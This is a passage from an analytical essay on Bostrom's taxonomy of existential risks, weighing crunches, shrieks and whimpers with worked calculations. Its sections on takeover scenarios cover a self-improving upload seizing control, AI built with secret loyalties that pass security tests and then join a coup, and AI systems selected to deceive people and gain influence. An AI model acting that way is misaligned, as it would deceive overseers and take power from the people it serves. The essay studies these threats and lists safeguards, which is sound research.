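A defender could answer that Bostrom values the opportunity to become posthuman, without wanting to force it on anyone. Beard and Torres quote a 2003 paper in which he calls "having the opportunity to explore the transhuman and posthuman realms" the core value of transhumanism. His definition of a crunch partly supports this reading, because it requires that humanity's potential be "permanently thwarted". A society that chose a simple life but could change its mind would not have lost its potential. But this reply fits less well with his remark about technology, where he counts simply failing to develop a technological civilization as a disaster.

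Defenders can also argue that people are biased towards the way things are now. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord argued that people who think it would be bad either to raise or to lower a human ability such as intelligence should explain why the current level is about right. Few people today would want to return to a time when many children died before five, and posthumans might feel the same way about a life that ends at eighty. This is a good reason to take posthuman life seriously, but it does not show that missing it would be nearly as bad as extinction.

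Another reply is that, at the same annual risk of 1 in 300,000, humans would have about a 96 percent chance of dying out within a million years. Without technology, they could not deflect an asteroid or leave the Earth when the Sun eventually made it uninhabitable. So technology may be necessary even if only survival matters. But humans would need telescopes and spacecraft for this, and might not need to become posthuman.

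Greaves's definition helps show how much better posthuman life would have to be for Bostrom's view to hold. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a posthuman future is worth 100, and humanity has an even chance of each, so the expected value of the future is 50. At Greaves's 90 percent threshold, permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe only if it were worth less than 5. At a 50 percent threshold, it would have to be worth less than 25. Someone who valued a peaceful million years of ordinary human life at 10 would call it an existential catastrophe only under the 50 percent threshold, and someone who valued it at 40 would not call it one under either.

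## A future narrowed by one mind or one regime

Humanity could also become posthuman but lose most of what made that future desirable. Bostrom called this outcome a shriek and gave shrieks a substantial probability. Besides a superintelligence with faulty goals, the causes he named were an uploaded mind that surpasses everyone else and a world government that permits only a little of what a posthuman world could contain. In these last two cases, the resulting future may be exactly what the upload or the government wanted.

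### The transcending upload

In the first scenario, researchers upload someone's mind before anyone has built human-level AI. The upload becomes more intelligent by running faster, adding computing power or streamlining its own design. Eventually it is clever enough to find further improvements itself, and each new version is better at finding the next. If this happens suddenly, one mind becomes superhuman while everyone else stays roughly human-level. It invents powerful technologies, stops other people from uploading and arranges the world to suit itself, which Bostrom wrote would in the worst case be worse than worthless.

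The order of inventions matters because people who already had human-level AI could use it to watch the upload and compete with it. Bostrom ranked this shriek first, but AI has since advanced far more quickly than uploading. If researchers ever upload a person, they will probably already have powerful AI, and the upload will have rivals from the start.

Bostrom also allowed that it might be important to reach superintelligence through uploading instead of AI. A successful upload would keep the original person's values, so it would at least begin with human motives, though these can include a wish to rule.

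The upload also has to improve faster than others can catch up. Suppose ability can be treated as a single number, an upload starts six months ahead of its nearest rival, and each needs six months to double its ability for the first time. If every later doubling takes half as long as the one before, then after about 11 months the upload is 16 times as able as when it began, and the rival has not yet doubled once. If every later doubling instead takes twice as long, the upload's advantage shrinks from about 1.4 times the rival's ability after 18 months to 1.2 times after three and a half years. Self-improvement therefore leads to domination only if improvements keep getting easier to find, or if the early lead is already enough to win.

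Finally, the upload has to shut out its rivals. At first it is a program on a computer that other people may own, and they could pause it or run several uploads at once. Robin Hanson, whose 1994 article on uploads Bostrom cites, expected people to make many copies, which would compete for work. A selfish upload could copy itself to gain allies, but each copy would be just as selfish and might also want to rule. The upload would also have to wait for factories and experiments, even if it ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain and lived through a year in about nine hours.

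### A few people with the first superintelligence

In Bostrom's other scenario, an intolerant world government, perhaps founded on mistaken religious or ethical beliefs, becomes stable and decides to allow only a small part of the good that posthumans could achieve. Unlike the static government among the crunches, it lets at least some people become posthuman.

Bostrom suggested that a small group could form such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. If the machine appeared suddenly and was powerful enough to take over the world, the future might reflect only the peculiar values of its owners or designers. This danger remains even if engineers learn to make a superintelligence do exactly as it is told, because it would then carry out its owners' bad wishes as well as their good ones.

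Bostrom said that whether the outcome was a shriek would depend on the owners' values, and he thought a single world authority might prevent one kind of whimper. It would be reckless to rely on a good outcome, because people who seize power are unlikely to be a random sample of humanity, and nobody could remove them if they turned out badly.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, examined how a small group might take power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their starting point is that people who seize a country have always needed others to help them. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders. Advanced AI could remove this check in three ways:

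1. A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person.
2. The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup once the army had deployed them.
3. A few insiders could keep the best systems to themselves and use their superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power step by step.

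This analysis makes Bostrom's scenario more plausible. He imagined a sudden superintelligence able to take over the world, but loyal AI soldiers might be enough for a coup, even if AI improved gradually. As precautions, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and give several independent groups access to their best systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

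A coup in one country would not be an existential disaster unless the new rulers also came to dominate the rest of the world and kept power permanently. Other countries with nuclear weapons would have every reason to resist. But AI could make a global dictatorship last much longer. Dictators have usually lost power through revolt, betrayal or death. Loyal machines would protect them from revolt and betrayal, and the medicine of a posthuman world might greatly postpone death. The plotters would, however, have to hand armed force to AI systems that might not be loyal to them.

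### What counts as desirable

Bostrom admitted that nobody can recognise a shriek without knowing what is desirable. He assumes part of the answer even when he describes the repressive regime, because he calls its convictions mistaken. The regime's leaders would presumably think they had achieved nearly everything worthwhile and saved humanity from a shriek.

Suppose a regime fills the galaxy with extremely happy minds that are all alike. Someone who thinks only total happiness matters might consider this close to the best possible future, while someone who values freedom, friendship and variety would call it a shriek. They could agree on every fact about the regime and still disagree about whether it was an existential disaster.

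Bostrom replied that some scenarios would count as shrieks under most reasonable interpretations. This is convincing for an upload that keeps the whole future to itself, since hardly anyone else's values would favour that. It is less convincing for a regime that gives everyone a thousand healthy years but permanently forbids them to alter their minds or leave the solar system. Most people alive now would probably think this future wonderful. But if the best possible future were worth 1,000,000 and this one 1,000, it would achieve only 0.1 percent of what was possible. The more posthumans could in principle achieve, the easier it is for an excellent world to count as a disaster.

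Bostrom later advised people to preserve their ability to discover what is valuable and act on it, which partly solves this problem. One can then object to the generous regime without first deciding which rules are best, because nobody could ever change its rules. But a constitution that guaranteed freedom forever would also be impossible to change, and many people would welcome it. Distinguishing the two still requires some judgement about values.

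### A smooth transition that comes too late

Bostrom's most unusual example of a shriek involves no tyrant. It is a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years away, and it counts as a shriek only if much of what makes such a world desirable is that it includes as many as possible of the people now alive. Even then, it would not count if medicine greatly extended lives or most people had their bodies frozen for later revival.

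Bostrom gave the death rate as 150,000 people a day, which is about 55 million a year, or 4.4 billion over eighty years. The number of people alive in 2002 who would miss the transition is not exactly 4.4 billion, because some of those who died would have been born after 2002 and the death rate would rise as the population aged. About 6.2 billion people were alive in 2002. If they had an average of 40 years left and a constant risk of death, about 14 percent would survive for eighty years. On that rough assumption, some 5.3 billion would die before the transition.

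Even a loss this large does not clearly meet Greaves's definition of an existential catastrophe. Suppose the transition is otherwise certain, extinction has zero value, and all the value of the posthuman future depends on including the people alive in 2002. The delay then destroys about 86 percent of the expected value, which exceeds her 50 percent threshold but not her 90 percent one. If only half the value depends on including those people, the loss is about 43 percent and exceeds neither.

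The example also has strange consequences. In a note, Bostrom accepts that on this view daily deaths are part of a disaster already under way. At the death rate he gives, more than 1.3 billion people have died since the paper appeared. Every earlier generation would have suffered the same disaster in full, yet people born later who lived to see the transition could find that nothing had gone wrong for them. Whether an existential disaster had occurred would depend on whose lifetime one started from, although the formal definition concerns intelligent life as a whole.

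### The timing of superintelligence

Bostrom did not commit to this view in 2002, but he returned to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. He compares developing it to having a risky operation for a fatal disease, rather than to playing Russian roulette. He points out that, without superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day.

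His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let them live for about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, a launch increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent.

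People could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes tables of the best delay for many combinations of assumptions. These are the results if safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, with and without a 3 percent annual discount on future years of life:

| Risk if launched now | Best delay, no discount | Best delay, 3% discount |
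|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system they can study directly. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. His phrase for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

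The shorter delays depend heavily on the simplifying assumption that people face a constant risk of death. If they have 40 years left on average, that risk is 2.5 percent a year. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, this would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the figure Bostrom gives. Real deaths are concentrated among the old, so fewer people would die during a short wait than his model implies. With the actual death rate of about 0.76 percent in his formula, the best delay for a 20 percent risk rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now living will rise as they age, but it would still be years.

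A more basic problem is that the model omits shrieks. In it, superintelligence either kills people or gives them long lives of positive quality. In 2002 Bostrom had described a world that might be worse than worthless, and longer lives would make such a world worse. If 1,400 years of servitude are as bad as 1,400 good years are good, then even with a low risk of extinction, a launch is worthwhile only if the chance of the good outcome exceeds the chance of servitude by at least about 3 percentage points.

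The model also does not account for who benefits. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Suppose a small group killed 97 percent of humanity and the remaining 3 percent lived for 1,400 years. The average across the original population would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now, so the simple calculation would favour the launch.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent. Häggström, who is 58, worries that the race to superintelligence may kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom does not present the paper as his final view. When he posted it, he wrote that an analysis covering future generations "might never get done", and he warns that the results do not by themselves support any policy. In 2003 he showed that even very long delays can be right for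 someone who counts future generations equally, if they reduce existential risk.

He also thinks a badly designed AI pause could lead towards the outcomes he called shrieks and crunches. Governments might build a powerful system of control to enforce it, and the world might become more totalitarian. An exemption for national security could put AI under military control and make a coup easier. A temporary ban might become permanent.

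For these reasons Bostrom is relatively favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, since it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But during such a pause a few insiders would have sole access to the world's most powerful system, one of the conditions that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think could make a coup possible. The developer could reduce that danger by letting independent groups examine the system and monitor how staff used it.

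## Evolution that removes what people value

A posthuman civilization could lose what made it worth having even if no tyrant ever ruled it. Bostrom called such a loss a whimper, and the one that worried him most would come from ordinary competition. Beings who spent some of their time and wealth on things people now value would slowly lose ground to beings who spent everything on growth. He thought this danger should weigh heavily in long-term planning.

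The other whimper Bostrom named is conquest by hostile aliens with much better technology. Aliens might also destroy a civilization by accident, if one of their physics experiments pushed empty space into a lower-energy state. He classed this as a whimper only because it would be slow. Even if attackers moved at the speed of light, they would need at least a million years to cross a civilization a million light years wide from one edge. He was content to leave the problem to future generations, since nobody can do anything about it now.

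### The argument in the appendix

Bostrom set out the evolutionary whimper in an appendix, as a chain of eleven links that he offered as a suggestive story and not a proof. He developed it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), which he had circulated as a draft in May 2001. The eleven links come down to five claims:

1. Evolution has produced valuable things on Earth, but nothing guarantees that it will continue to do so.
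2. Digital minds could copy and redesign themselves quickly, so evolution would speed up enormously.
3. The activities people value may not be the most productive ones.
4. Beings who spend resources on such "hobbies" will therefore fall behind those who do not.
5. Only coordination across the whole civilization can change what evolution rewards.

Bostrom first addressed people who see history as steady progress from microbes to minds. He pointed out that observers would find such progress in their own past even if life had died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arose, because the other planets would have no observers. And even if this progress was nearly inevitable, the next stage might be worse.

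The second claim depends on how uploads would reproduce. Humans need about fifteen years to mature, so their evolution is slow. An upload could copy itself as soon as it had a computer to run the copy on, and the copy would already be an adult. If uploads doubled in number every day, one upload would have more than eight billion copies after 33 days. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until most uploads could barely afford to keep running. Bostrom thought people had avoided this for two centuries only because they reproduce slowly and mostly do not try to have as many children as they could. Among uploads, the few who tried to make as many copies as they could would soon be the majority.

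### What might disappear

Bostrom described two ways this could end. In the first, the Mindless Outsourcers, uploads pay others to do more and more of their thinking. An upload might buy time on an arithmetic module, then pay for a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally let an executive module run its life. Uploads who insisted on doing these things themselves would be like people who knit their own cardigans. Eventually the economy might consist of modules joined in whatever way was most efficient. It could be rich and technologically advanced but contain no consciousness.

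In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are conscious but spend all their time on drudgery, improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They have no art, friendship or jokes, because none of these is economically productive.

The first scenario is more convincing as a disaster, because nothing can go well for anyone in a world without consciousness. Calling the second a disaster depends more on present tastes. A medieval monk might say that modern people have given up nearly everything worth living for, but few modern people would call that change a whimper.

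A sceptic can reply that evolution produced play and art in the first place, so they must be useful. One explanation is that they work as signals. A peacock with a huge tail shows that it is fit enough to carry the burden, and a person who can write poetry or throw lavish parties shows intelligence or wealth. Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that this would protect them:

- Many such displays attract mates, and uploads would not need mates.
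- Auditors might inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, just as a bank today trusts account statements more than an expensive watch.
- Some signals have no value in themselves. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl people, in the American Northwest, competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

These points show only that play could vanish. Bostrom also acknowledged that mental abilities might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, which would limit outsourcing. He saw no strong reason to believe that evolution would or would not lead to such a world.

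### Relative and absolute loss

Hobbyists could lose what they own and die out, or they could keep it while their share of the total shrinks. Bostrom expected them to die out unless property rights were enforced almost perfectly, because more efficient competitors could rob them or influence governments to pass unfair laws. With near-perfect enforcement, only their share would shrink.

Suppose hobbyists and their competitors begin with equal wealth. The hobbyists' wealth grows 2 percent a year and the competitors' wealth 3 percent, compounded continuously. After t years the hobbyists' share of the total is

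1 / (1 + e^(0.01t)).

| Years | Hobbyists' wealth | Competitors' wealth | Hobbyists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 20 | 27% |
| 230 | 99 | 992 | 9% |
| 460 | 9,900 | 985,000 | 1% |
| 920 | 98 million | 970 billion | 0.01% |

After 460 years the hobbyists have about 1 percent of the total, yet they are nearly 10,000 times richer than when they started. In 2002 Bostrom said that such a loss might be a whimper, depending on how much potential it wasted. But two years later he called it a disaster even if the hobbyists never lost anything they owned, because their competitors would use up resources that the hobbyists could have put to better use.

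In a whimper, the things people value survive only to a minuscule degree compared with what was possible. If everyone in the example had been a hobbyist, total wealth after 460 years would have been about 19,800, and the hobbyists have half of that. A loss of half is serious, but it is not a whimper. As long as there is plenty of room to grow, the competitors do not harm the hobbyists by getting richer. Bostrom noted that unconscious robots might even help the hobbyists by enlarging the total.

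The conclusion changes once resources run out. The reachable universe is finite, so every star would eventually have an owner. If ownership then followed the shares in the table, hobbyists would have 1 percent of everything after 460 years and 0.01 percent after 920. If the competitors did nothing of value with the rest, a 0.01 percent share would clearly be a whimper, and a 1 percent share would come close. But if the competitors' lives were even a fifth as good as the hobbyists', about 20 percent of the possible value would survive, and the result would be hard to call a whimper.

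### The race for unclaimed space

Property rights would be hardest to enforce in places that nobody had reached yet. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled how colonists might settle such places. They send out "seeds" that land at stars and other "oases", grow colonies and launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis. Hanson announced the paper on the Extropians mailing list in March 1998, and Bostrom was among those who commented on it.

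Hanson argued that after enough generations only the fastest colonists would remain at the frontier, whatever the first settlers had wanted. Suppose colonies waited long enough to launch 1,000 seeds, of which ten arrived. A colony that left sooner with only 100 seeds would still expect one to arrive, and its descendants would pull ahead. Colonists would keep giving up growth for speed until, on average, only one seed from each frontier colony succeeded.

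Tougher seeds would be extremely valuable. If it takes a trillion ordinary seeds for one to survive the journey, a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far would do equally well, as would a thousand that can penetrate four times as far. Each doubling of range reduces the number needed to its square root. Frontier colonists would therefore devote heavy resources to getting through, and would have no reason to stay anywhere and build a lasting civilization.

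Hanson compared the colonization race to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Bostrom cites Hanson's paper for the fear that such a race could burn up the cosmic commons, but in Hanson's account much would remain. He was partly trying to explain how colonists could have passed through our region and left so much starlight and matter unused. More patient settlers might still use what the first wave ignored, though Hanson acknowledged that he had not properly modelled slower waves of colonists with different values.

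Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, made a stronger objection in 2012. He imagined two civilizations: the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy almost exactly. They race at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies they can reach, and only then start using resources for happiness. Their probes must carry extra instructions for this final stage, but these add little to the huge stores of data and heavy machinery that probes already need. Shulman guessed that the instructions might slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion, which would leave them a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years.

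Even that handicap would eventually matter in an infinite universe, but expansion puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race would end before the gap grew. Shulman also expected error-correcting codes to prevent the instructions from mutating along the way.

In the growth example, the time hobbyists take to fall to 1 percent depends heavily on the size of their handicap. It is about 4.6 divided by the difference in growth rates, which gives 460 years for a difference of one percentage point and 460 million years for one millionth of a point.

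Long journeys would weaken selection too. According to *Space races*, Hanson's settlers make short hops, so competition acts over many generations. If probes flew directly to distant galaxies, there would be few generations, and strategies might differ.

Shulman's argument seriously weakens the claim that a colonization race must destroy what people value. It applies less to a crowded society of uploads, where someone who wants to enjoy life now cannot put it off for billions of years. The Eudaimonians would also have to defend their galaxies after they stopped racing. And someone would first have to build their probes and give them the right instructions.

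### The singleton

Bostrom doubted that a society could prevent ruthless competitors from ever appearing. Error-checking would stop random mutations, but minds could still change in unexpected ways as they learned, improved themselves or combined modules. Some people alive today would also gladly give up leisure and make endless copies of themselves. Keeping out every such variant might require a completely static society, which he thought undesirable in itself.

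Bostrom proposed changing which traits evolution favours. A government could tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise hobbyists, so that a mind that enjoyed music could compete with one that only worked. Even if everyone wanted hobbyists to exist in the distant future, a free market alone would probably not protect them, because their survival would be a public good, like protection from existential risk.

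But a tax of this kind makes a country less competitive. Its rivals would grow faster and eventually dominate it, unless it foresaw this and dropped the policy. Bostrom concluded that controlling evolution would require a singleton, which is a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it does not need to be perfectly efficient.

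A singleton could be a democratic world government, a friendly superintelligence, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a widely shared moral code that people reliably enforced, rather than a dictatorship. It could contain many different ways of life and interfere very little. It might hold together across space by building a desire to obey its basic laws into every colonist it sent out, and by waiting to settle other stars until it knew how to do this reliably.

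The later paper *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) also made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Bostrom's stronger claim, that only a singleton would be enough, has some gaps. If defending territory were much easier than attacking it, a slow-growing society could survive beside fast-growing ones, though it would still lose the race for unclaimed space. Bostrom also described how hobbyists might survive a general war by joining the winning side, if future minds could prove that they were permanently committed to an alliance. He argued that such an alliance would in effect be a singleton, and that people could form one without the war.

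To resist evolution, a singleton must have no external competitors and must prevent any internal challenge to its constitution. A bad world government with the same two features might last forever. The result would be a crunch or a shriek, depending on whether the government let anyone become posthuman. Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, global and oppressive regime, and he left open what anyone should do about it now.

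Making the singleton democratic would not fully solve the problem. An upload that copied itself a million times might claim a million votes, and the fastest copiers could then repeal the taxes meant to restrain them. A democracy of uploads would have to limit either copying or voting.

Suppose that without a singleton there is a 30 percent chance of a whimper, and that a singleton would certainly prevent it. If a permanent tyranny would be equally bad, forming a singleton makes sense when the chance of it becoming a tyranny is below 30 percent. Nobody can estimate either probability well. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because no government could recall probes that had already left at close to the speed of light. Bostrom thought the only feasible way to avoid this whimper might be to prevent the race from starting.

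### Gradual disempowerment

Bostrom was thinking of a distant society of uploads and space probes. Later writers applied similar reasoning to AI companies and governments. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection requires only variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions. He expected competing companies and armies to favour systems that replaced people, deceived them when that was useful, and gained influence. But developers choose which systems to copy, so the process is partly like dog breeding, and selection can favour obedience if buyers and regulators reward it.

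In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described a process they call gradual disempowerment, which does not require any AI system to seize power. The economy, culture and states have mostly served people because they depended on people to work, create and fight. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. A government that draws its income from AI instead of from its citizens' work has less need to listen to them. It could also use AI to shape their beliefs, which would make it harder for them to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think this disempowerment could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction. They also think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

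The scenario resembles the hobbyists' decline, with ordinary people as the inefficient competitors. But it could happen before anyone became posthuman, so it would not strictly be a whimper in Bostrom's sense.

The main objection is that people may stop earning wages but can still own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, rapid copying may drive those wages down to subsistence. This is the same population pressure that made Bostrom pessimistic about uploads, but here it leaves human owners rich. Governments could also tax AI earnings heavily. People with most of the money would also decide which culture AI produced, because they would be paying for it.

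Such an economy might leave a few owners and officials with nearly all the power. The critique's author accepts this and concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment end either with a few people in control or with AI systems that do not do what people want. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes. The leaders of a few countries and companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and would have strong reason to cooperate to stop such a loss of power.

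Defenders reply that companies and states, not individuals, deploy most AI, and that these institutions serve people less faithfully than they seem to. Ordinary people may also find it hard to own a share of the whole economy. The critique contains a scenario that supports the defenders. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and people gradually persuade themselves that it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on goals of their own. A sensible minority keeps its investments but controls less of the economy each year, which would put it in the same position as the hobbyists in the table.

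A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it, redirect it or shut it down, so people could change course whenever they disliked the direction. But competition would remain, and a company that used this control to slow down would lose business to one that did not, unless a government restrained both.

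Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, as if society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers or voters who expect to lose control may organise long before they lose it. He thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, and not only from AI itself.

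This makes a smooth decline less likely, at least while AI still depends on people who can strike, vote or refuse to buy it. Foresight can also speed up a decline. Bostrom thought that hobbyists who expected to lose might give up their hobbies early to stay competitive. What people value would then disappear before any competitor had taken it from them.

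## How likely Bostrom thought an existential disaster was

Bostrom gave one figure for existential disaster as a whole, writing that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion and set no time limit. He did not give a separate probability for any hazard on his list.

The 25 percent figure is hard to interpret because it has no time limit. A 25 percent risk spread evenly over one century is about 0.29 percent a year, while the same risk spread over a thousand years is about 0.03 percent a year. In the paper's next paragraph, Bostrom discusses the greatest risks over "a couple of centuries or less", which may be the period he had in mind. If he meant all of future time, 25 percent is low, because a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would add up to more than that after about 2,900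 years.

In *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, Bostrom (2006) repeated the 25 percent figure and conceded that such numbers involve a lot of subjective judgment. He also suspected publication bias, since people who think the risk is high may be more likely to write books about it. By then he thought existing nuclear stockpiles were probably too small to cause extinction even in an all-out war, but he did not revise his estimate.

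### Adding up the hazards

Bostrom described two ways of estimating humanity's chances of avoiding an existential disaster. The direct way is to give each hazard a probability, add the probabilities and subtract the total from one. Doing this well requires knowing, for example, how much harder it is to build a defence against self-copying machines than to build the machines, and whether superintelligence will arrive before nanotechnology.

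Adding the probabilities of separate hazards counts some futures more than once. Suppose three independent hazards each have a 10 percent chance of causing disaster. The sum is 30 percent, but the chance of escaping all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the true risk is 27.1 percent. With twelve such hazards, the sum would be an impossible 120 percent, but the true risk would be about 72 percent.

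Adding the probabilities is valid if each one is the chance that a given hazard will be the first to end humanity's prospects, because only one hazard can be first. Bostrom may have meant this, though he did not say so. It makes little difference to his own figure, since he never assigned the probabilities that the method requires.

### The Great Filter

The indirect way relies on general facts about the world instead of guesses about particular technologies. One such fact, known as the Fermi paradox, is that people have seen no sign of extraterrestrial life, although the universe contains an enormous number of planets. Bostrom followed Hanson in concluding that at least one step between a suitable planet and a civilization that visibly colonises space must be extremely improbable. Hanson called this step the Great Filter.

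Suppose the galaxy has a billion suitable planets and none has produced a visible civilization. The chance that any given planet produces one is then probably no more than about one in a billion. If one planet in a thousand gets as far as humans have, only about one in a million of those can go on to produce a visible civilization, and humanity's prospects are terrible. If only one in a billion gets this far, the lack of visible civilizations is no reason to worry about the later steps.

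Bostrom thought the filter might well be in the past. His candidates included the first self-replicating molecules, the change from simple cells to complex ones, oxygen breathing and sexual reproduction, all of which took a very long time to appear. But he noted that a step can be slow without being improbable. Oxygen breathing could not evolve until microbes had produced enough oxygen, which took hundreds of millions of years, but after that it was almost certain to evolve. He concluded that the argument could provide little information about humanity's chances.

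Sandberg, Drexler and Ord gave a stronger reason not to worry in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They argued that the silence seems puzzling mainly because people multiply single best guesses and ignore how uncertain each one is. In their simplest example, a star's chance of producing a civilization is the product of nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the averages gives one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it is empty is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If the factors vary over their whole range, that chance rises to 21 percent, because several factors may be close to zero at once.

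They then used realistic ranges, with an especially wide one for how often life begins. Before considering the lack of visible aliens, they found a 52 percent chance that humans are alone in the galaxy. Afterwards the chance was between 53 and 99.6 percent, depending on how strong that evidence is.

The same calculation suggests that the filter is at the origin of life. New evidence changes the least certain estimate most, and here that was how often life begins. The silence lowered the typical estimate of that rate by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but it lowered the typical estimate of a civilization's lifetime by a factor of about two at most. Sandberg and colleagues therefore considered the silence very weak evidence that humans will soon die out. They also pointed out that self-destruction would have to be extraordinarily reliable to explain the silence, since even a 99 percent rate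 would leave many survivors if civilizations were common.

That conclusion would change if people became much less uncertain about the early steps toward intelligent life. This is why Bostrom thought that finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, and that finding multicellular life would be especially depressing.

In September 2025 NASA announced possible signs of past microbial life on Mars. JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) identifies a sample that the Perseverance rover drilled from an ancient riverbed as the mission's best candidate for such signs. Stony Brook Medicine's *Martian Mudstone Evidence from the Perseverance Rover Is a Potential Biosignature* (2025) describes the proposed signs as small dark nodules and ring-shaped marks with dark rims and bleached centres. Gohd's *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient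 life on Mars?* (2026) reports hundreds of detections of organic material in two mudstones. But according to Inyama's *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (2026), ordinary chemistry could also have made these molecules, and scientists would need samples on Earth to settle the matter.

Even confirmed Martian microbes might not be bad news. Impacts can throw rocks from one planet to another, so life on Mars and Earth could have a common origin. If the microbes had arisen independently, life would probably be common in the universe, but complex cells and intelligence might still be rare.

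### The doomsday argument, simulations and good stories

Leslie raised his own estimate of the risk with the doomsday argument, in which people reason as if they were randomly chosen from all humans who will ever live. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose the total will be 200 billion if humanity dies out soon and 200 trillion if it does not. A random human is a thousand times more likely to be among the first 200 billion if humanity dies out soon than if it does not. Someone who began with a 5 percent probability of early extinction would therefore raise it to 98 percent.

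Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory but that humanity's actual case does not meet its conditions. He did not list the conditions in the paper. In his book *Anthropic Bias*, also from 2002, he argued that the result depends on the reference class, the group from which people imagine themselves drawn at random. Nothing compels people, he argued, to include distant descendants whose situation and knowledge would be very different from their own.

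Others reply that a person is a thousand times more likely to exist if a thousand times as many people exist, which exactly cancels the shift and restores the 5 percent. Simpson (2016) argued in *Apocalypse Now?* that this reply fails once one considers how observers might be distributed through the universe. He put the risk of global catastrophe above 0.2 percent a year, or about 18 percent a century. Because the dispute is about how to reason, new facts about nuclear weapons or viruses would not resolve it.

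Bostrom also counted his simulation argument as grounds for pessimism because it rules out many attractive futures. But not every future it leaves open is a disaster. For example, posthuman civilizations may rarely simulate their ancestors because they have lost interest or decided that doing so is wrong.

Bostrom's last indirect consideration was a psychological one he called good-story bias. People learn about the future largely from films and novels, so scenarios that make good stories may seem more realistic than they are. Films often show heroes defeating an invasion, but seldom show humanity suddenly dying out with no warning and no successor, because that would be dull to watch. He suggested that people should therefore give more weight to boring disasters, and possibly to existential risk as a whole. The correction might also lower the estimated probability of some hazards on his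 own list, such as gray goo and hostile aliens, which make good stories.

Bostrom treated other evidence of bias cautiously. In one survey, 94 percent of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, which suggests that people are too optimistic about themselves. But other research found that the public overestimates many common health risks, and neither result shows how people judge the risk of extinction.

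### What survivors can learn from their own survival

Humanity has survived for about 80 years since the first atomic test. Normally, a record like that would put an upper limit on estimates of the yearly risk, r. The chance of 80 years without a disaster is (1 − r)⁸⁰, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 3.7 percent, so one could say with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk is below 3.7 percent.

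However, only survivors can look back on their record, which creates a bias called an observation selection effect. If a million civilizations each faced a 10 percent risk of extinction every year, about 220 would remain after 80 years, all with a perfect safety record. If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent, about 923,000 would remain, with the same record. Bostrom concluded that humanity's past success in avoiding extinction gives no reason to expect future success, at least if there are enough planets for some civilizations to survive by luck.

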